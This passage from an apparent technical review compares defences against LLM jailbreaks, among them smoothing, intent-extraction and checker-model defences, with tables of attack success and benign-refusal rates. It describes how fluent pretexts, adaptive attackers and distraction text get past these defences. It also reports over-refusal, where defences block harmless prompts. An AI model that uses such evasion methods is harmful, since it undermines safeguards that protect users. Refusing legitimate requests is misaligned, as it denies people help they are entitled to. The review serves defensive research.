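In another example, an automated attempt to reword a harmful request had removed the harm, leaving only a content creator's question about how to reach a large audience online. Llama 2 gave ordinary publishing advice in response to the full prompt. After masking, the prompt no longer mentioned content, and the model replied that the question was unclear and could be harmful. Liu and colleagues score replies by searching for refusal phrases, so the useful advice would count as a successful attack and the second reply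 as a successful defence.

The table gives their main results for Vicuna-13B, as percentages. For the last column, an attacking program had up to 20 rounds to revise each of 50 requests against the defended model.

| Defence | Attack success, reworded prompts | Attack success, added strings | Innocent questions answered | Attack success, adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 82.5 | 97.8 | 92 |
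| SmoothLLM, one copy | 68.3 | 24.2 | 90.9 | 96 |
| RA-LLM, one copy | 34.2 | 8.3 | 95.2 | 90 |
| IBProtector | 19.2 | 1.7 | 96.5 | 52 |

Phrase matching doesn't explain the whole improvement. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the replies to reworded prompts at 3.0 out of 5 without a defence and 1.5 with IBProtector. The extractor was trained on prompts from the same two attack methods, but it also worked against three others, reducing their success rate from 88.6 to 18.9 per cent.

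The comparison is unfair to SmoothLLM and RA-LLM because Liu and colleagues ran each with a single damaged copy of the prompt in the main tests, to keep the amount of computation similar. This removed SmoothLLM's vote and RA-LLM's repeated checks. IBProtector needs only one call to the target model, and it increased the average time per prompt from 4.6 to 4.9 seconds.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops existing jailbreak prompts may fail against an attacker who revises prompts to get past it. IBProtector made this harder, raising the average length of a successful attack from 6.1 rounds without a defence to 15.6. But the attacker still succeeded with 52 per cent of the requests, and might have succeeded with more if allowed more than 20 rounds.

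RA-LLM did much better in Cao and colleagues' own adaptive tests, where two automated methods that optimised their prompts directly against it never succeeded. They suggest this was because RA-LLM always gave the same fixed refusal, which provided no information about what to change. The failures may therefore reflect the limits of these methods more than the strength of the defence. In Liu and colleagues' test, the attacker succeeded against RA-LLM 90 per cent of the time, although RA-LLM may have been running with only one copy.

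Robey and colleagues found that added strings optimised against an approximation of SmoothLLM worked no better than ordinary ones. They did not adapt reworded prompts in this way, although SmoothLLM was already less effective against those.

### Tests since 2025

Most of the original results come from models that are now obsolete, and later evaluations are less favourable, especially on how the defences affect innocent users. Li and colleagues, who developed a competing defence, tested erase-and-check and SmoothLLM in 2025. Erase-and-check used about 9,000 extra tokens per prompt, and its 20 checks took 4.2 seconds when run one after another and 0.9 seconds when run together. SmoothLLM's ten copies took 2.0 seconds when run one after another and 0.5 seconds when run together. SmoothLLM also lowered accuracy on ordinary benchmarks from 69.7 to 58.0 per cent.

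Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, found an even greater loss on a test of detailed instructions, such as writing a letter entirely in lower case. Their own defence, DR-Smoothing, adds a repair step in which each damaged copy is corrected, paraphrased, summarised or otherwise rewritten before the target model reads it. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages. The two columns for reworded prompts refer to an older and a newer method of writing them, and the adapting attacker used the older one.

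| Defence | Added strings | Reworded, older method | Reworded, newer method | Adapting attacker | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 32 | 60 | n/a | 61.6 |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3 | 6 | 34 | 6 | 34.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0 | 24 | 53 | 28 | 31.3 |
| DR-Smoothing | 1.0 | 10 | 38 | 12 | 58.0 |

Erase-and-check stopped more reworded prompts than the other defences did, but apparently by blocking a great many prompts of every kind. It either passes a prompt to the target model unchanged or blocks it, so the model probably followed fewer instructions because erase-and-check blocked harmless prompts. If it blocked easy and difficult harmless prompts equally often, it must have blocked about 44 per cent of them.

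*SoK* (2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, supports this estimate. With erase-and-check, Llama-3.1-8B refused 46.8 per cent of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 8 per cent without a defence and 10 per cent with SmoothLLM. Kumar and colleagues' safe prompts were evidently much easier to recognise as safe than XSTest's. Neither defence reliably stopped attacks. Across nine kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded on average 21 per cent of the time with erase-and-check and 20 per cent with SmoothLLM, and in the worst cases 46 and 60 per cent respectively.

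DR-Smoothing preserved almost all of Qwen's ability to follow instructions. This suggests that the earlier defences lose quality because the target model has to recover the request and carry it out at the same time. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the model did not follow an instruction to use lower case when given the damaged prompt, but did once the prompt was repaired. However, repairing each copy takes extra processing, and these results come from the defence's developers.

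Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six newer and larger open models, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts. The prompts came mostly from public sources and were not adapted to any defence. Four of the models refused every prompt without a defence, so a defence could lower attack success only on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. Across all six, average attack success was 13.3 per cent with no defence, 15.2 per cent with SmoothLLM and 13.2 per cent with erase-and-check.

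Pratap and colleagues conclude that a defence can make a model less safe, because SmoothLLM raised attack success on Phi-4 from 24 to 38 per cent. The evidence is weak because this was the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and they did not adjust their statistical tests for the number of comparisons. Attack success on DeepSeek-R1 also rose from 0 to 11 per cent with erase-and-check, which only blocks prompts and can't make a model more likely to answer them. That rise must come from chance, errors by the judge, or a difference between their version of erase-and-check and the original.

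Their explanation of why these defences don't help is more convincing. The defences rely on the attack being in a small, fragile part of the prompt. A fluent pretext carries the attack in the meaning of the whole text, so there is no separate string to delete, and misspelling a few words changes little. The ability that lets a model recover a damaged request also lets it recover the pretext around it.

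Self-denoised smoothing, one defence in their study, hides 30 per cent of a prompt's tokens and asks the model to fill the gaps before the software checks the result. This may remove gibberish from a prompt, because the model tends to replace it with ordinary words. When the prompt uses a fluent pretext, however, the model can usually infer the missing words from the remaining 70 per cent, so it rebuilds the jailbreak. Results varied widely, with attack success falling from 56 to 28 per cent on Granite but rising from 24 to 36 per cent on Phi-4.

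## How do defences that extract the user's intention work?

Some defences produce a short statement of what the user wants instead of deleting words from the prompt. The target model, or a second model, then uses this statement to judge the request.

The simplest version needs only extra instructions. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024), the target model first states the essential intention behind a prompt, then uses that statement when it answers. This depends on the model recognising the intention behind a jailbreak prompt as it reads the prompt. Later designs use a small separate program, a second language model, or a target model with extra training to identify the intention.

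### SecurityLingua: a note in the system prompt

Li and colleagues built SecurityLingua in the same way as LLMLingua-2, but trained it to keep the words that state the request. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write any, turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its context.
2. A classifier converts each list into a probability that the word belongs to the request. If a word consists of several tokens, the software averages their probabilities.
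3. The words that score above 0.5 form the extracted intention.
4. The software adds this text to the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's instructions, and sends the user's own prompt to the target model unchanged.

In one example, the user asks the model to play a trader in a detective novel who deals in forbidden goods and never turns down a mission. The encoder reduces this to "devise a theoretical plan for selling these illegal goods online". The target model then receives this in its system prompt as a statement of what the user wants.

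The encoder scores all the words in one pass, which is much faster than writing a summary one token at a time. On average, SecurityLingua added 25 milliseconds and 32 tokens, about 11 per cent of the length of the original prompt. Because it only selects words, it can't invent details the way GPT-4 did when it rebuilt the meeting transcripts, but it can still mislead by leaving something out.

### How the encoder learned which words to keep

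The training data consist of 221,000 prompts, about 122,000 benign and 100,000 malicious, with every word labelled "keep" or "drop". Li and colleagues produced this data in two ways. For long prompts, they asked a language model to pick out one continuous passage stating the central intention. For short prompts, they asked a model to add context and detail, and used the original short prompt as the correct extraction.

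Each prompt went first to GPT-4o, which refused to process more than 73.7 per cent of the malicious ones, even though it was only asked to shorten or extend the text. Mistral Large processed almost all of the prompts GPT-4o refused, and a Llama model with its safety training removed processed the last 0.7 per cent.

The models didn't always copy words exactly. For example, one user asks about running a pawn shop to sell goods "not obtained through the legal process", and the shortened version mentions "stolen goods". "Stolen" isn't in the original, so it has no exact match to label. To assign the labels, the software took each word of the shortened version and searched for a similar word near the previous match in the original. Li and colleagues then discarded the examples with the most invented words and those with the worst matches.

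The paper reports an average compression ratio of 0.72 for these examples, defined as the short version's length divided by the long version's. By that definition, the encoder would have learned to keep most of each prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the 11 per cent it kept in the tests. The ratio may instead be the share removed.

### SecurityLingua's results

Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives their results as percentages. The last two columns show GPT-4's scores on ordinary exam questions with each defence in place.

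| Defence | Attack success, all attacks | Strongest attack, Llama 2 | Strongest attack, GPT-3.5 | Strongest attack, GPT-4 | Exam accuracy | Exam questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 90 | 93 | 78 | 69.7 | n/a |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 0 | 4 | 56 | 58.0 | 4.1 |
| Erase-and-check | 4 | 25 | 8 | 10 | 69.3 | 3.8 |
| Intention Analysis | 10 | 33 | 23 | 33 | 71.1 | 0 |
| Trained input filter | 6 | 18 | 13 | 21 | 68.6 | 2.1 |
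| SecurityLingua | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 72.0 | 0 |

The averages in the first column make every defence look good, because in four of the twelve combinations of model and attack, the attack never succeeded even without a defence. Results for the strongest attack show the differences between defences more clearly. The trained filter is a small encoder like SecurityLingua, but it blocks prompts itself instead of advising the target model. It let through three to seven times as many of the strongest attacks as SecurityLingua, which suggests that leaving the decision to the target model helps.

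The apparent gain in accuracy is less convincing. Most of it comes from GSM8K, where GPT-4's score rose from 50.5 to 57.5 per cent. The 50.5 per cent baseline looks too low, because GPT-4o solved about 90 per cent of the intact GSM8K problems in the CAVEWOMAN tests. The extra text may only have changed how GPT-4 presented its answers.

The exam questions also don't resemble harmful requests, so the absence of refusals doesn't show how SecurityLingua would treat a novelist or a security student. Li and colleagues report no tests on misspelled or shuffled prompts, or against attackers who adapt to the defence. Such an attacker would have an unusual opportunity, because SecurityLingua copies the user's words into the system prompt.

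### SelfDefend: a second model checks the prompt

*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sends each prompt to two models at once. The target model starts writing its answer, but the software holds the answer back while a second model checks the prompt. If the second model outputs "No", meaning it found no problem, the software releases the answer. Otherwise, the user gets a refusal that names the harmful part.

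The second model gets one of two instructions. The direct version is to copy out any part of the prompt that breaks the safety rules. The intent version is to sum up the request in one sentence and then judge that sentence.

Which version works better depends on the model. Wang and colleagues first used the same model in both roles and tried ten kinds of attack. With GPT-3.5, average attack success fell from 66 per cent to 60 with the direct version and to 24 with the intent version. With GPT-4, it fell from 32 per cent to 5 with the direct version and to 9 with the intent version. Writing out the intention seems to help a weaker model more, perhaps because it breaks the judgement into two easier steps.

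Running GPT-4 twice is expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts on 38,961 harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows how well the resulting checker protected other models. The attack figures are averages over the ten kinds of attack, and the last three columns show how many of 805 ordinary requests were answered. All figures are percentages.

| Target model | Attack success, no defence | Direct | Intent | Answered, no defence | Direct | Intent |
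|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 15.4 | 12.8 | 97.7 | 94.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | 31.5 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 97.3 | 94.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 97.1 | 93.9 | 96.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 57.5 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 98.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 97.0 | 93.9 | 96.4 |

The intent version caused innocent users almost no problems on these requests, but the requests were everyday questions and coding tasks, which are as obviously safe as Li and colleagues' exam questions.

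For nine of the ten attacks, Wang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for certain phrases. Their list for the GPT models includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a harmful answer containing either would count as a refusal. Differences in scoring and in how the attacks were run can change the results greatly. For the same rewording attack on an undefended Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 0 per cent and Wang and colleagues report 59 per cent. Attack success rates from different papers therefore can't show which defence is best.

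The two versions differ most on fragmented requests, which split a harmful request into parts and disguise some of the words. With GPT-4 as the target, 58 per cent of these attacks got past the direct version and 17 per cent got past the intent version. The direct version needs a harmful passage to copy, and a fragmented request may not contain one. The intent version writes a summary, which can put the parts together. SecurityLingua also selects words from the prompt, so it probably has the same weakness as the direct version.

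An attack on SelfDefend succeeds only if both models miss the harm. On the fragmented requests, the direct checker missed 71 per cent and GPT-4 answered 74 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, the attacks would have succeeded 53 per cent of the time (0.71 × 0.74). The actual rate was 58 per cent, so the two models tended to miss the same requests, which reduced the protection gained from using a second model.

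SelfDefend adds very little delay because the check runs while the target model is writing. Across all the attacks and ordinary requests, the delay averaged 0.03 seconds for the direct version and 0.08 for the intent version, compared with 21.8 seconds for SmoothLLM. SelfDefend still uses extra computation, because a model with 7 billion parameters has to read every prompt and the target model writes some answers that nobody will see.

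Attackers can also target the checker. When Wang and colleagues added text designed to distract it, the checker cleared 21 per cent of harmful requests with the direct version and 17 per cent with the intent version.

### Intent-FT: the target model states the intention

In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) train the target model to identify the user's intention itself. Their method, Intent-FT, starts with 100 jailbreak prompts, each paired with the plain harmful request it disguises. A teacher model uses each pair to write a short explanation of how the disguised prompt leads to the plain request, followed by a safe reply. The target model learns to produce the explanation and reply from the disguised prompt alone.

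Yeo and colleagues add 500 innocent prompts with explanations of the same kind, so that the model learns to state an intention every time. The explanations of innocent prompts don't include a verdict such as "this is safe", because a wrong verdict would lead to a wrong refusal. When the model is in use, the software ends each prompt with a marker that makes the model begin its reply by stating the intention.

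The table compares Intent-FT with Intention Analysis on two automated attacks that revise a prompt many times. It gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model and attack | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, reworded prompts | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, template with added string | 90 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, reworded prompts | 99 | 89 | 22 |
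| Qwen-2.5-7B, template with added string | 99 | 92 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reworded prompts | 98 | 60 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, template with added string | 63 | 48 | 0 |

Intention Analysis barely protected Qwen. An example in the paper shows why instructions alone may not be enough. When a prompt asked how a character in a novel would break into a company's network, Qwen followed the Intention Analysis instructions but accepted the attacker's own account of the request. It described the intention as authentic storytelling and gave the steps. After Intent-FT, Qwen described the novel as a disguise and refused, but offered general advice on writing about computer security.

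The models' ordinary abilities changed little. Accuracy on three reasoning tests fell by 1.6 to 4.8 points for Llama, while the changes for the other two models ranged from −1.3 to +1.9. On XSTest's harmless questions that sound alarming, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often than before, whereas more conventional safety training raised refusals substantially. Stating the intention first therefore seems to help a model look past an alarming word. When asked how to "smash" an exam, for example, the model correctly took this to mean doing well.

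Yeo and colleagues also retested jailbreak prompts that had worked on the untrained models, this time giving those models the intentions that Intent-FT had produced. GPT-4.1-mini then refused almost all of the prompts, Llama refused many more than before, and Qwen improved only a little. This supports SecurityLingua's approach of showing a model a statement of the request, but the statement helps only if the model is inclined to refuse such requests.

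### What happens when the extraction is wrong

| | SecurityLingua | SelfDefend | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads for intention | A small encoder | A second language model | The target model |
| Form of the extraction | Words selected from the prompt | A copied passage or a one-sentence summary | A written explanation |
| Main cost | 25 milliseconds and 32 tokens per prompt | A second model running on every prompt | Extra training, and a longer reply every time |
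| Who decides | The target model | Either model can refuse | The target model |
| If the extraction misses the harm | The target model may still notice it | The target model may still refuse | The model has no second opinion |
| If it wrongly suggests harm | The target model can disregard it | The software blocks the prompt | The model will probably refuse |

An extraction mistake matters least in SecurityLingua, because the target model also has the full prompt and can reject the note about the user's intention. But a wrong note can still make a harmless request look dangerous or a dangerous one look harmless. For example, if the encoder selects only "write a detective story" from a dangerous prompt, the system prompt presents the request as harmless.

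*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a way to reduce mistakes in judging intention. A separate model judges the intention of the whole conversation several times, and each judgment counts as a vote. If neither verdict leads by at least two votes, the model reconsiders the prompt together with the competing arguments. This should help with borderline cases, but voting doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

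Software can also look for the user's intention in the model's answer. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTINEL, a defence that compares passages of the prompt with the reply while the target model is writing it. The matching passages should reveal the real request, because a harmful answer has to be about the harmful subject. SENTINEL scores these passages using the model's refusal direction and stops the reply if the score is too high. Attack success fell to around 5 per cent or less. The method needs access to the model's internal states, and its threshold is set so that about 2.5 per cent of benign prompts would exceed it.

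### Do reasoning models still need the help?

None of the tests of SecurityLingua, SelfDefend or Intent-FT used a model that reasons before answering. These defences seem to help less on models that are already hard to attack. SelfDefend's intent version lowered attack success by 59 points on Mistral-7B but by 7 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where attacks succeeded much less often to begin with.

OpenAI's o1 could already restate a disguised request in plain English and refuse it, so a model like this gains little from a note stating what it has already worked out. Failure to understand the request may not be the main reason models comply. In the experiment where GPT-4 played both roles, it complied with 32 per cent of the jailbreak prompts as the target model, but missed only 7 per cent of the same prompts when told to look for harmful passages. It must therefore often have been able to recognise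 the harm in requests that it answered.

When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned only briefly, it likewise tended to miss the harm in divided requests that it had pieced together. A capable model may therefore benefit more from a separate instruction to judge whether the request is harmful than from a restatement of it. If the prompt is heavily damaged, a note from a small encoder could even hinder the target model, which may read the prompt better than the encoder does.

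### Is the extracted phrase the "true intention"?

The words that SecurityLingua selects, which Li and colleagues call the user's "true intention", can serve different intentions. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* includes a small experiment with 24 requests, such as how to get into a locked iPhone. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 62 per cent of them without an explanation, 33 per cent with an innocent one ("it's my own phone and I forgot the passcode"), and 71 per cent with a harmful one, such as wanting to read a former partner's messages.

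SecurityLingua would plausibly extract the same few words in all three cases. The target model would still receive the innocent explanation in the prompt, but its system prompt would state as fact that the user wants to get into a locked phone. If the model gives more weight to the system prompt, it may refuse to help the phone's owner.

The training data make this more likely. Li and colleagues had a model add personal or professional context to short requests, then used the original requests as the correct extractions, so most of the added context was labelled "drop". The encoder therefore learned to discard a user's circumstances, whether they were a pretext or the reason the request was innocent.

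A related defence shows that emphasising the core of a request can make a model refuse more safe requests. *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) also leaves the prompt whole, but increases the target model's attention to the words that state the core intention while the model writes the first few tokens of its reply. On Llama-2-7B, this lowered average attack success from 32 to 1 per cent, as judged by another model, but raised refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 32 to 66 per cent. Refusals on OR-Bench's hard set fell from 92 to 86 per cent, so the effect isn't uniform, but the XSTest result is a good reason to test SecurityLingua on the same questions.

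Splitting a prompt into several intentions can also lead a defence to reject innocent prompts. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *SAID* (2025), the target model lists the intentions in a prompt, the software tests each one separately, and a single refusal rejects the whole prompt. As with erase-and-check, every extra test is another chance to reject an innocent prompt. A novelist's request is especially vulnerable, because the model may list the crime separately from the novel, and the software would then test the crime without its fictional context.

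Two extractors can also disagree about the same prompt. In an example from *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026), a user tells the model to act as a repeater and quotes a book's argument for abolishing all borders. One extractor describes the user's intention as abolishing borders, while the other describes it as reinforcing the book's view by having the model repeat it. The second description at least includes the repetition task, but the prompt doesn't show why the user wants the argument repeated.

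To measure whether SelfDefend's extractions were faithful, Wang and colleagues compared each one with the plain request behind the attack, on a scale where identical texts score 1. On prompts with an added string, the direct version scored 0.95 and the intent version 0.91. On fragmented requests, the direct version scored 0.79 and the intent version 0.86. But the comparison covered only prompts that the defence had caught, so it left out the cases where the extraction was most likely to be wrong.

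One of their failures shows how hard it is to define a correct extraction. An attacking program reworded a request for a blog post urging gambling addicts to take out payday loans as a request for a neutral post on the pros and cons. The intent version summed up the new request accurately and judged it harmless. Wang and colleagues count this as a mistake because the original goal was harmful. But the reworded request is no longer for what the attacker wanted, and a journalist could send the same words.

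A more careful note to the target model would describe the prompt without stating the user's intention as fact. For the locked phone, the note could be "The user asks how to get into a phone and claims to own it." Developers could test such a note on sets of requests that differ only in the user's explanation, and check whether the model helps the owner more often than the former partner.
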